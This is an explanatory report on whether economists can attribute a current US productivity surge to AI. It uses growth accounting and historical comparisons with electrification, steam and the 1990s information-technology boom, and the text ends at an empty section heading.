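# Can economists attribute a growth surge to AI while it is still happening?

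## What does it take to say that AI caused growth?

Growth attribution means trying to establish how much of a change in a country's growth rate is due to a particular cause. Economists have done this for electricity and computers, mostly years afterward. They are now trying to do it for artificial intelligence while firms are still adopting it. The United States has the richest data for this and the most active debate.

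In the United States, output per hour of work has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s, and AI has spread into ordinary businesses over the same years. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the rise in output per hour at 2.4 percent for the year to the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 1.5 percent a year from late 2007 to late 2019. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research group, finds that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 4.6 percent at the beginning of 2024 to 10 percent. In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau widened its survey question to cover AI in any business function, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of firms used AI between that December and the following May. Some of that jump comes from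 the new wording.

AI use and productivity growth could rise together without either causing the other. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that industries where more firms use AI have tended to raise output per hour faster. They call the link suggestive, because causality can run both ways and other influences may move with adoption. An industry that is already growing quickly, for example, has money to spare for new software. Alberto Musalem (2026), who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, writes in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that AI is a plausible contributor but unlikely to be the only one, since firms facing rising costs have invested heavily in many kinds of automation for several years. If a warehouse installed robots in 2022 and an AI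 scheduling tool in 2024, and ships more parcels per hour in 2025, its accounts won't show how much each contributed.

Even estimates of AI use, the supposed cause of the growth, depend on whether a survey asks firms or individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports from two separate surveys that about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images on request) for work that November.

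### What the productivity figures measure

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, lists many reasons it can rise, including new technology, better-skilled workers, better management and more equipment for each worker. Economists call a rise in capital per hour worked capital deepening, and they count software and research as capital, along with buildings and machines. A surveyor who swaps a tape measure for a laser scanner measures more rooms in an hour, and the firm has paid for that gain by buying the scanner.

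Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs, both labour and capital. Its growth is the part of output growth that growth in those inputs doesn't explain. Economists often treat it as a gauge of technical progress, but it also reflects better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers and money from weak firms to strong ones. Since 2022, US output per hour has grown much faster than TFP. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), the San Francisco Fed interprets the gap as a sign that workers have better tools but broader efficiency gains have yet to arrive.

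Over short periods, TFP can also appear to grow when technology hasn't improved. When orders surge, firms run their machines for longer and their staff work harder. Counts of machines and hours don't fully record this, so output rises faster than measured inputs. Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, built the standard American series that adjusts for this, by subtracting estimated changes in labour effort and in the length of capital's working week. The adjustment can turn measured growth into a decline. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) series has TFP growing by 1.1 percent before the adjustment and falling by 0.42 percent after it. The adjustment is itself an estimate, and the quarterly version leaves out other corrections, such as one for imperfect competition, because the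 data are too limited.

### The growth-accounting identity

Growth accounting splits output growth into the contributions of labour, capital and TFP. The American economist Robert Solow set out the method in 1957. It starts from a production function,

Q = A × f(K, L)

where Q is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Over a short period the growth of output is then

growth of Q = a × growth of K + (1 − a) × growth of L + growth of A

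The weight a is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1 − a is the share that goes to workers. Using these shares as weights requires assuming that markets are competitive, so that firms pay for each input what its last unit adds to output, and that doubling every input doubles output. Under these assumptions, if capital earns 40 percent of income, a 1 percent rise in capital raises output by 0.4 percent.

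Labour input can grow because people work more hours or because the workforce becomes more skilled and experienced, so statisticians divide L into hours and a quality term. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides leaves the identity on which most of the debate about AI and productivity rests:

growth of output per hour = a × growth of capital per hour + (1 − a) × growth of labour quality + growth of TFP

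In one year, an invented economy's output grows by 3 percent and its hours worked by 0.5 percent, so output per hour grows by 2.5 percent. Its capital grows by 3.5 percent, so capital per hour grows by 3 percent. Labour quality improves by 0.5 percent, and capital earns 40 percent of income.

| Component | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 0.4 × 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Labour quality | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 |
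| TFP growth | 2.5 − 1.2 − 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Growth of output per hour | | 2.5 |

If staff and machines also worked harder that year, adding 0.4 points to growth, utilisation-adjusted TFP grew by only 0.6 percent. These numbers are realistic. From 1948 to 2018, output per hour in US private nonfarm business grew by 2.2 percent a year, with capital contributing 0.9 points, labour quality 0.2 and TFP 1.1, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*.

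TFP is calculated by subtraction, so it absorbs every error in the other terms. Suppose statisticians in the invented economy had missed some investment and capital per hour had really grown by 4 percent. Capital deepening would then account for 1.6 points of growth, and TFP growth would fall from 1.0 to 0.6 even though output was the same.

### Why the accounting does not settle the cause

Suppose AI servers and software make up 0.5 of the 1.2 points of capital deepening. An economist can correctly report that AI capital contributed 0.5 points to growth. But the causal effect of AI is how much slower output per hour would have grown without it. Without AI, firms would have spent some of the same money on other equipment. If that equipment would have added 0.3 points, AI's effect through capital was 0.2 points. AI may also have caused some of the 1.0 points of TFP growth, which the table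 doesn't break down by source. If it caused 0.4 points of TFP growth, its full effect was 0.6 points; if it caused none, its full effect was 0.2. The table would look the same in both cases.

Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by Harvard economist Jason Furman that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. Without this investment boom, Furman thought, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more, which in very rough terms might have made up about half of the difference. On that guess, the boom caused closer to half of the growth than 92 percent. The 92 percent figure does not measure what the boom caused because it does not account for the extra growth other sectors would probably have had without it.

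In *Notes on Growth Accounting* (1998), the Harvard economist Robert Barro describes growth accounting as a preliminary step towards studying the fundamental causes of growth. He finds it most useful when the forces that drive investment are largely independent of those that drive technology. AI fits that condition poorly, since firms are buying servers because they expect the technology to improve.

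Spillovers cause a subtler problem. If firms learn from one another's investment, each new machine also raises output at firms that did not buy it. Capital's true weight then exceeds its income share by some amount b, and the standard calculation wrongly counts b times the growth of capital as TFP growth. With b at 0.1 in the invented economy, 0.35 of the 1.0 points of TFP growth would be due to capital. Economists cannot calculate b from income figures, because a machine's owner earns nothing from what other firms learn from it. They can try to estimate the weights by regression instead, but, as Barro points out, regressions tend to attribute to capital technical improvements that happened to arrive at the same time.

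To estimate AI's effect on growth, we need to know how much the economy would have grown in the same years without AI. No statistical office can measure that, so economists have to approximate it. One common way is to project an earlier trend forward and attribute any growth above it to AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Soto, Thieu and Allen, who monitor the economy for the Federal Reserve, describe this approach for investment in computers, with a baseline from before 2023. They warn that it may become less reliable over time as other trends affect the comparison.

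### Detection and attribution

Climate scientists faced a similar problem earlier and divided it into detection and attribution. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines detection as demonstrating that something has changed in a defined statistical sense "without providing a reason for that change". A change counts as detected if the probability that natural variability alone would produce it is small, for example under 10 percent. Attribution means evaluating the relative contributions of several causes and stating the statistical confidence in the result.

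For productivity, detection means establishing that trend growth has shifted, whatever the reason. This is hard because quarterly figures fluctuate and a few good years can be luck. The San Francisco Fed's economists note that a period of high growth is usually obvious only with some hindsight, and that observers recognised the 1990s surge only once it was well under way. Attribution also requires estimating how much of the shift is due to AI rather than other automation, a recovery in which people work harder, or a change in which industries are growing.

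An economist can detect a growth surge without learning anything about AI's part in it. Equally, if AI added half a percentage point a year to growth while an ageing workforce took half a point away, AI's effect would be real, but the trend would stay flat and no test would find a break in it. To credit a surge to AI, an economist has to show both that the surge exists and that AI caused a specific part of it.

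### Three ways AI can raise measured growth

AI can affect the economy through spending on data centres and chips, firms' use of AI, and faster invention. Attributing growth to AI is harder because the evidence for each appears in different data and at a different time.

AI first adds to GDP through spending. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the centre later proves useful. This spending shows up within months in the figures for construction, software and computer equipment, but it is hard to isolate because the national accounts have no line for AI and the equipment figures include ordinary office computers. Much of the hardware is also imported, and GDP counts only domestic production. Soto and colleagues combined the relevant categories, subtracted imports, and found that AI spending contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 through the first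 quarter of 2026. The contribution varied considerably between quarters because imports rose sharply in some of them.

Once installed, the equipment counts as capital deepening in growth accounting, with its usual return included from the start. If the servers sit idle, the capital term rises but output does not, so measured TFP falls by the same amount. A building boom can therefore lower the figure that many economists watch for signs of technical progress.

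Gains from use arrive later, in the industries that adopt the tools. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a field study in which call-centre operators became 14 percent more productive with an AI assistant. If many firms had such gains, output per hour would grow faster in industries where AI can do much of the work, such as finance and information, than in construction or hospitality. Whether the gain counts as capital deepening or as TFP can depend on how the firm pays. A bank that buys its own servers and software adds to its capital, but if it rents the same capability by the month, it is buying a service, and the labour saving shows up mostly in its TFP.

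Baily and colleagues use the light bulb to explain why faster growth may not last. Better lighting raised output per hour as workplaces adopted it. Once every workplace had bulbs, the extra growth stopped, though output per hour stayed at its higher level. If AI tools eventually raise output per hour by 5 percent and take ten years to spread, growth runs about half a point higher for a decade and then returns to its old rate. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and prompted further inventions, including new factory layouts. Economists call this a general-purpose technology. Five years into a surge, an economist cannot tell from output per hour alone which pattern is under way.

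Faster invention would leave the weakest early evidence. Baily and colleagues compare this effect to that of the microscope, which made research more productive and so could raise growth for much longer. If AI helps a laboratory find a better battery, the gain shows up years later as higher TFP among carmakers and power companies that may use no AI themselves, so comparisons between heavy and light users of AI would miss it. Until then, the evidence is outside the national accounts, for instance in patents. In 2025 Baily and colleagues judged that generative AI had features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but added that its effect on growth depends on how fast firms absorb it, which took a long time with earlier technologies of this importance.

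### What counts as reliable, and as soon enough

In this report, an attribution is reliable if it has a stated error range and better estimates made later still fall inside that range. It counts as made during the surge if economists can produce it within a few years of the onset, when a central bank or finance ministry can still act on it. The range also has to be narrow enough to be useful. A claim that AI adds between zero and three percentage points a year to growth would almost certainly hold up, but the range would be too wide to be useful, since total American productivity growth has averaged just over two percent a year since the 1940s.

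An early estimate of AI's contribution needs a range at least wide enough to allow for data revisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth in output per hour for the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, then raised it to 4.9 percent, mainly because it revised output up. Its figure for growth over the four quarters to then rose from 2.1 percent, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*, to 2.4 percent. That 0.3-point increase is a third of the gap between the revised figure and the 1.5 percent average of the 2007–2019 cycle. It came only from revisions to output and hours, before anyone had estimated capital, utilisation or AI's share.

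## Why did computers take so long to show up in the productivity figures?

In July 1987 Robert Solow, the economist who had set out growth accounting thirty years earlier, wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. American firms had been buying computers for more than three decades, yet productivity growth had slowed. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1998), a review by a former chief economist of the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that output per hour grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1 percent a year afterwards. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell from 1.9 percent a year to 0.2. Productivity growth slowed in most other industrial economies too.

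Economists had two puzzles to explain, why productivity growth slowed after 1973 and why heavy spending on computers had not sped it up again. The Harvard economist Zvi Griliches insisted that the slowdown had nothing to do with computers. As for the second puzzle, either computers were already adding a lot to growth and the figures missed it, in which case better statistics could have settled the matter in 1987, or they were not yet adding much, and economists could only wait.

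### A small share of the capital stock

The simplest explanation was that computers were still a small part of the economy. In growth accounting, an input that earns a tiny share of income adds little to growth, however fast it grows. According to Triplett, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found in 1994 that computing equipment made up 2.0 percent of the capital stock in 1993 and earned about 0.9 percent of income. At that share, a computer stock that grows by 25 percent a year adds only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Oliner and Sichel estimated that computers contributed 0.09 points of the 3.42 percent total annual growth in the 1970s, and 0.21 points of 2.27 percent between 1980 and 1992.

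Oliner and Sichel then tested their result. Including all information-processing equipment, such as telephones and photocopiers, raised the contribution for 1980 to 1992 to 0.35 points. Adding software and the labour of people who worked with computers gave 0.40 points for 1987 to 1993. When they assumed that computers earned far more than other equipment, as some studies of individual firms had suggested, the contribution of computing equipment still reached only 0.3 or 0.4 points. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who valued computers differently, estimated it at 0.12 to 0.15 points for 1979 to 1996.

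People saw computers on every desk because firms kept buying them. By 1997 computers made up about 14 percent of business spending on equipment. But firms discarded them within a few years, so the stock of computers stayed small.

This explanation holds up well for output growth, but the basic calculation leaves out spillovers and any extra return on computers. Both would appear in TFP, which was hardly growing. Computers could therefore have had a large hidden benefit only if something else was dragging TFP down or statisticians were failing to count a good deal of output.

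### Output that was hard to count

Griliches thought the productivity figures were missing the gains from computers. More than 70 percent of private computer investment in the United States went to trade, finance, insurance, property and other services, where output is hardest to measure. A steel mill's output can be measured in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for the output of a bank or a consultancy. Statisticians estimate real output by dividing sales by a price index. If the index treats better service as a higher price, they overstate inflation and understate output.

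Poor measurement does not always understate productivity. Triplett cites researchers who built better measures of bank output and found that TFP in banking fell during years when official output per hour was rising sharply. The effect of cash machines is also unclear. A withdrawal from a machine costs the bank about half as much as one at the counter, but customers make about twice as many, so the bank saves almost nothing. Customers gain convenience, but the bank usually doesn't charge for it. That convenience has limits, and one large bank quickly lost many customers when it steered them away from its tellers.

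Some gains also went abroad. Triplett describes a toy company that used to manufacture in the United States. Computers and cheap communications let it design toys at home, contract the manufacturing to Asian factories, ship directly to American shops and handle its billing offshore. Its profits rose, but only its head office remained in the United States, and statisticians had no good way to measure what a head office produces.

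Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the errors also got worse after 1973. The economic historian Paul David tested this in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Hard-to-measure industries grew from about 50 percent of private output in 1947–1969 to about 60 percent in 1969–1990. That shift lowered measured growth in output per hour by 0.13 points a year, less than 12 percent of the slowdown. David and Moses Abramovitz then made extreme assumptions in favour of the theory: that price indexes had overstated inflation by 1.6 percent a year since the 1940s, and that the whole error came from those industries. They could still explain only 12 percent. Triplett adds that the slowdown was abrupt, whereas measurement errors would have built up slowly. He guesses that the errors hid some of the computer's contribution, but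 not enough to resolve the paradox.

David and Triplett disagreed about new products. Statisticians usually add a product to a price index only after it has won a sizeable market, by which time its steepest price falls are over. David argued that if computers helped firms launch products faster, the indexes would have missed more and more of these falls. Triplett replied that productivity depends on the rate at which new products appear, not their number. The average American grocery shop carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994, so its range quadrupled in the first period and only doubled in the second. David answered that a shop can replace most of its products without changing how many it carries. He estimated that new products rose from about 9 percent of supermarket stock in 1975 to 46 percent in 1992. David's argument is stronger, but he did not estimate how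 much growth the indexes missed.

### Gains taken from rivals, and money wasted

Computers might also have raised their buyers' profits without increasing national output. Suppose a stockbroker buys faster terminals, trades ahead of its competitors, and gains a million dollars that they lose. The country has spent resources on terminals and has no more output, so measured TFP falls. Triplett cites a stock market study which concluded that better information changed who received the gains and added nothing to productivity. This could explain why studies of firms found high returns while the national figures stayed flat, but Triplett doesn't estimate how much of the return it explains.

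David interpreted the high returns differently. Firms that bought computers also retrained staff and reorganised work, and when researchers allowed for this, most of the extra return disappeared. On this view, the retraining and reorganisation were a second investment that went uncounted. Economists later developed this idea into the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first understates and later overstates true productivity.

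Firms certainly wasted some of the money they spent on computers, but waste is unlikely to be the full explanation, because managers would have had to keep making the same expensive mistake for decades. Triplett quotes a newspaper report from 1998 that companies abandoned 42 percent of their technology projects before completion. David estimates that owning an office computer could cost ten times its purchase price once support, training and repairs were included. In the 1980s, offices also replaced machines built only for word processing with general-purpose computers, which could do more but were not designed to do any one job quickly.

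### The electric motor

David had offered a more hopeful explanation in 1990, in an article comparing the computer with the electric dynamo. Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in 1881, but at the end of the 1880s electric motors still made up less than half a percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share was about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and it passed 50 percent only around 1919. Factory productivity then surged, about forty years after the first stations opened.

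*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains why factories took so long to benefit from electricity. In older factories, water or steam power turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, many owners kept the shafts and used each electric motor to turn a section for a group of machines. The larger savings came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one department without stopping the whole plant. But that meant building a new factory, and owners did not want to scrap old ones that still worked. Electricity was also expensive until regional utilities lowered their rates after about 1914.

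Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to capital and labour, grew by more than 5 percent a year in American manufacturing from 1919 to 1929, after three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause must have been something they shared. David and Wright do not think it was electricity alone. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade before. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer, which suited the new factories. The 1920s surge is the standard example of a delayed payoff from technology, but it had at least two causes, which reinforced each other.

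According to David, computers in the late 1980s were at about the same stage as factory electrification at the start of the century. Computers provided 0.56 percent of the services of American business equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. A cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on TFP growth only after it has spread to more than half of its potential uses, so it was too early to be disappointed by the productivity figures.

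Triplett was not convinced, because the price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, whereas electricity prices began to fall only in electricity's fourth decade. Computers therefore replaced mechanical calculators almost at once, and firms put them to their most valuable uses first. As computing became cheaper, firms also used it for trivial jobs, which were worth less. On this view, firms had already made the largest gains, and waiting would not bring a surge.

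David answered that chip prices were the wrong comparison, because a business needs software as well as hardware. Sichel had estimated that the price of hardware and software services together fell by 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993. The price of electric power fell by 6.8 percent a year in the decade after 1902 and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. More importantly, the pace depended on how quickly firms could change everything around the machine. David had the stronger argument about reorganisation, but it could not settle the question at the time, because a technology with a long lag and one with no payoff produce the same flat figures until a payoff arrives. David accepted this, and warned against using the electric motor to predict that a surge must come.

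### Were long lags the rule?

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) offers a second historical check by applying growth accounting to Britain from 1760 to 1910. Its estimates combine stationary engines and railways, and include both capital deepening and the falling cost of steam power and rail transport.

| Period | Steam's contribution to British labour productivity growth, percentage points a year |
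|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam made its largest contribution to productivity growth about eighty years later. Steam power was expensive and improved slowly. A horsepower of steam in a Manchester textile mill cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. By 1870, after engineers had learned to build safe high-pressure boilers, it cost £8. Steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock in 1830, so Oliner and Sichel's explanation for computers, that they were too small a share of capital to add much to growth, also fits early steam engines.

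Computers raised productivity quickly compared with steam. Crafts estimates that IT added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in American output per hour from 1974 to 1990, the years Solow was complaining about. Steam's contribution was never that large. Crafts suggests the real paradox may be "that so much was expected of ICT".

Long lags look normal, but their length depends on the starting date chosen. Firms first bought commercial computers in the 1950s, and American productivity growth picked up around 1996, a lag of about forty years, the same as for electricity. Measured from the first microprocessor in 1971, the lag was about 25 years. Three technologies with debatable starting dates are enough to expect a delay of decades, but not to forecast the year in which the next one ends.

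### How the statistics changed

Crafts's 0.68 points is more than three times what Oliner and Sichel found in 1994. Much of the difference comes from the later figure's wider scope, which includes software and communications equipment, as well as TFP growth in the industries that make IT. The later figure also uses statistics that had changed considerably since then.

In 1985, before Solow's remark, BEA began to adjust computer prices for quality using hedonic indexes. These estimate how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory, so a machine with twice the memory at the same price counts as a price cut. The economist Edward Denison found the resulting price falls suspiciously steep, and others objected that people with faster computers did not type letters any faster. Triplett replied that French statisticians had found similar falls, and that buyers had paid for the capacity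 whether they used it or not. The adjustment matters for attribution because a steeper fall in price means faster growth in real computer investment. Crafts compared American data with data from Britain, which still used older price methods, and estimated that the adjustment accounts for slightly less than 0.2 of the 0.68 points.

In January 1996 BEA introduced chain-type output measures. Until then its main measure had valued every year's output at the prices of one base year, which works badly when one product's price collapses. An economy might make 10 computers at $1,000 each and $90,000 worth of other goods, and some years later make 100 computers at $100 each and the same amount of everything else. Its output would have grown by 90 percent at the old prices but by only about 10 percent at the new ones. A chain-type measure compares each year with the next using the prices of both, and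 links the comparisons. This let BEA measure the shift towards IT without exaggerating it. It could also lower measured growth in the years after the old base year, so not all the statistical reforms made computers' contribution look larger.

The next change was in how the national accounts treated software. Before 1999 they counted most software that a business bought as a running cost, like electricity or paper. If an insurer spent $10 million on a claims system, the system added nothing directly to GDP or to the capital stock. In 1999 BEA began to count software as investment, including programs that firms wrote for themselves (Highfill and Samuels 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). The change raised both output and capital, so it could raise or lower TFP, but it let economists calculate a contribution from software using official data.

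In the late 1990s the Bureau of Labor Statistics extended quality-adjusted prices to more IT products and added measures of IT capital services to its productivity data. Capital services are the work that equipment and buildings do in a year, weighted by what they would cost to rent. Suppose a computer and a warehouse are each worth $1,000, and an owner needs a 5 percent return. If the computer loses 30 percent of its value in a year and the warehouse loses 3 percent, the owner must charge $350 in rent for the computer but only $80 for the warehouse. A dollar of computers therefore counts for more than four times as much as a dollar of warehouse. The ratio is similar in Jorgenson and Stiroh's figures for 1993, where computers were 0.5 percent of the capital stock but 1.8 percent of capital services.

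Whelan (2000) argued in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* that the official computer stock was still too small for measuring computers' effect on productivity. The official figure measured what old machines were worth, and firms often retire computers that still work because better ones have appeared. Whelan's larger estimates of the working stock gave computers a larger effect on productivity.

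### Thirteen years

Highfill and Samuels count about 13 years from Solow's remark to a consensus that IT had contributed significantly to American growth. They say it took that long because the consensus depended on more years of data, better statistics, new research, and a real acceleration in the production and use of IT.

About nine of the 13 years were a real delay. On the estimates that Crafts uses, output per hour in American nonfarm business grew by 1.36 percent a year from 1974 to 1990, 1.54 percent from 1991 to 1995 and 2.43 percent from 1996 to 2001, so there was no surge to explain before 1996. But IT was already contributing 0.68 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1990, half of all growth in output per hour. Nobody noticed a break in the trend because the rest of the economy was doing so badly.

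Improving the measurements took roughly another three years, from the first chain-type figures in 1996 to the software revision of October 1999. Some of that time would have passed anyway, since economists needed several good years to tell a new trend from an ordinary boom. Even in February 2000, Whelan, at the Federal Reserve, had to use the older accounts because BEA would not publish matching capital stocks until that spring at the earliest.

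Research added perhaps one more year to the delay. Oliner and Sichel had already used the method in 1994 and mainly needed new data. Once they had it, opinion changed quickly. In January 2000, David described even the optimists among academic economists as waiting to see, and the influential studies that credited IT with much of the surge began to appear that same year.

Statistical agencies have more control over the measurement delay than over the other two, and they began measuring AI at an earlier stage than they did software. American firms had been buying software for decades before the national accounts treated it as an investment. Highfill and Samuels point out that the Census Bureau's 2019 business survey already asked firms about their use of AI from 2016 to 2018, years before chatbots that could write were widely known.

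## How was the 1990s surge credited to information technology, and did the verdict hold?

American output per hour began to grow faster at the end of 1995. By early 2000, about four years later, economists had credited most of the pickup to information technology (IT), using data that statisticians were still revising. Economists are now attempting something similar with AI, and the 1990s are a useful comparison because we know what happened next.

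By May 1999 Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan was arguing in public that the faster growth was partly a lasting change. A month later Robert Gordon of Northwestern University attributed it to the business cycle and the computer industry itself. Statisticians revised the national accounts that October. In the first half of 2000, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve Board published one of the two attributions to information technology that shaped opinion, and Dale Jorgenson of Harvard and Kevin Stiroh of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the other. IT investment then slumped, but productivity growth sped up again, contrary to what many analysts expected. Productivity growth slowed from the mid-2000s.

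### How the two studies divided the surge

IT can raise national output per hour through its production or its use. A chip factory that makes more chips with the same staff and machines raises total factor productivity (TFP). An insurer that gives its clerks better computers adds to capital deepening, but it raises TFP only if it gains more from the computers than expected from their cost. Both studies measured the effects of production and use separately.

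To measure how much the use of information technology added to growth, Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, split business capital into computer hardware, software, communications equipment and everything else. Each type's contribution to output growth is its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. Nobody records the income that computers earn, so they estimated it from the rent an owner would have to charge. For a personal computer in 1997, that was about 68 cents a year for every dollar of its value, half of it to cover the rapid fall in computer prices. Hardware's estimated share of business income rose from 1.4 percent in 1991–95 to 1.8 percent in 1996–99, while growth in the hardware stock rose from 17.5 to 36 percent a year. Hardware's contribution to output growth therefore rose from 0.24 to 0.62 percentage points a year.

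Oliner and Sichel inferred productivity growth in IT production from prices. If chip prices collapse while chipmakers pay the same for their inputs, the chipmakers must be getting far more chips out of those inputs, or they would go out of business. Intel's profit margin rose from an average of 20 percent in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99, which is evidence against the other possible explanation, that prices fell because of weak demand, such as Asia's in 1997 and 1998. Weak demand should have squeezed profits. Oliner and Sichel estimated that TFP in chipmaking grew by 45 percent a year in the late 1990s. Although chips were only 0.9 percent of business output, this added 0.41 points a year to TFP growth, a third of the national total.

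Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, used a broader measure of the economy that included the services people get from their own homes and durable goods. They found that output per hour grew by 2.4 percent a year in 1995–98, about a point faster than in 1990–95. Capital deepening accounted for 0.49 points of the pickup and TFP for 0.63, while slower improvement in labour quality subtracted 0.12. They traced much of the TFP gain to the industries that made IT and found little sign of spillovers to the industries that used it. Finance and other services, for example, had bought computers heavily but still lagged in productivity growth.

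### Where "about two-thirds" comes from

Oliner and Sichel concluded that IT explained about two-thirds of the pickup. The table shows their estimates of the contributions to growth in output per hour, in percentage points a year. The figures for chips outside computers are the total for computers and chips minus the computer industry's part.

| Component | 1991–95 | 1996–99 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
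| IT capital per hour | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| TFP in making computers and their chips | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| TFP in making other chips | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| TFP in the rest of the economy | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Other capital per hour | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Labour quality | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Output per hour | 1.61 | 2.66 | 1.05 |

The first two rows add up to 0.72 of the 1.05 points, or 69 percent. Including the chips that went into other products raises IT's share to 79 percent, so the headline figure depended on what counted as part of the industry.

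Computers might also have caused some of the 0.32 points in the rest of the economy, for instance by moving trade online. Oliner and Sichel checked this roughly, using a generous estimate of $135 billion in online sales in 1999. If selling online saved a tenth of the cost, the saving was $15 billion, about 0.2 percent of business output. Spread over four years, that is well under 0.1 points a year. They left the rest of the 0.32 points unexplained.

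Other economists using similar data got very different answers. Oliner and Sichel compared four estimates of how much business use of computer hardware alone added to annual output growth in the late 1990s. Karl Whelan's was 0.82 percentage points, their own was 0.58 for the same three years, and Jorgenson and Stiroh's was 0.36. The estimate by Michael Kiley, also at the Federal Reserve, covered a longer period, 1985–98, and was minus 0.27.

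Whelan assumed that computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them, which gave him a computer stock about a third larger. Jorgenson and Stiroh measured a larger economy, in which business computers have a smaller share, and assumed that a computer starts to contribute only the year after its purchase. Kiley assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's work so much that, during a boom in purchases, the disruption outweighs the benefit. Oliner and Sichel objected that, if so, training and support costs should fall sharply after the boom, whereas mature computer systems still need a lot of support. Their objection is reasonable, but in 2000 there was not enough data to rule out Kiley's view. The "two-thirds" estimate came with no overall error range, and a fair one would have been wide.

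### Was it only the boom?

Gordon's case in June 1999 rested on the temporary gain in output per hour that a boom brings. As Oliner and Sichel recount it, he removed the cyclical part and the effect of changes in price measurement, and found that trend growth in output per hour had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points. He attributed all of that rise to computer makers and none to the use of computers in the rest of the economy.

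Gordon's boldest claim no longer held after the October revision of the accounts, less than five months after he made it. On the new data he put the rise in the trend at 0.5 points, with 0.3 still from computer makers, so other causes could now explain some of it.

Gordon (2000), in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*, accepted that firms had bought huge numbers of computers and that makers of durable goods, including chipmakers, had done remarkably well. But he found that in the remaining 88 percent of the economy, trend TFP growth had slowed and trend growth in output per hour had not picked up. If he was right, firms outside durable manufacturing had gained little productivity from their computers.

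Oliner and Sichel replied that they had set out to explain actual growth, and that separating trend from cycle is difficult during an expansion. This reply defended their explanation of past growth better than it supported predictions of future growth. Because harder work shows up mainly in TFP, a cyclical boost would have inflated the 0.32 points in the rest of the economy more than the 0.72 points credited to IT. But a boom also encourages firms to buy computers, and the accounting cannot show how many they would have bought in an ordinary year.

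Four years later, Gordon largely withdrew the cyclical argument in *Five Puzzles in the Behavior of Productivity, Investment, and Innovation* (2004). He drew a smooth trend line through the productivity series, using a method in which each year's trend depends partly on the years that follow. With data ending in 1999, actual growth of 2.35 percent a year for 1995–99 split into 1.81 points of trend and 0.54 of cycle. With data up to 2003, the trend for the same four years rose to 2.08 percent and the cyclical part halved to 0.27 points. He concluded that sceptics had been right on the data they had in 1999, but that their argument no longer held once later data came in.

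He may have conceded slightly too much. His trend estimate uses data from later years, so the very fast growth of 2002 and 2003 raised the estimate for the late 1990s, whatever caused that growth. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) provided better support in *Explaining a Productive Decade*. They adjusted directly for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment, and also allowed for uncounted investment in intangible capital and the disruption from installing new equipment, which Kiley had stressed. After these adjustments, they still found that IT was a key driver of the pickup in 1995–2000.

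### Comparing industries that used IT with those that did not

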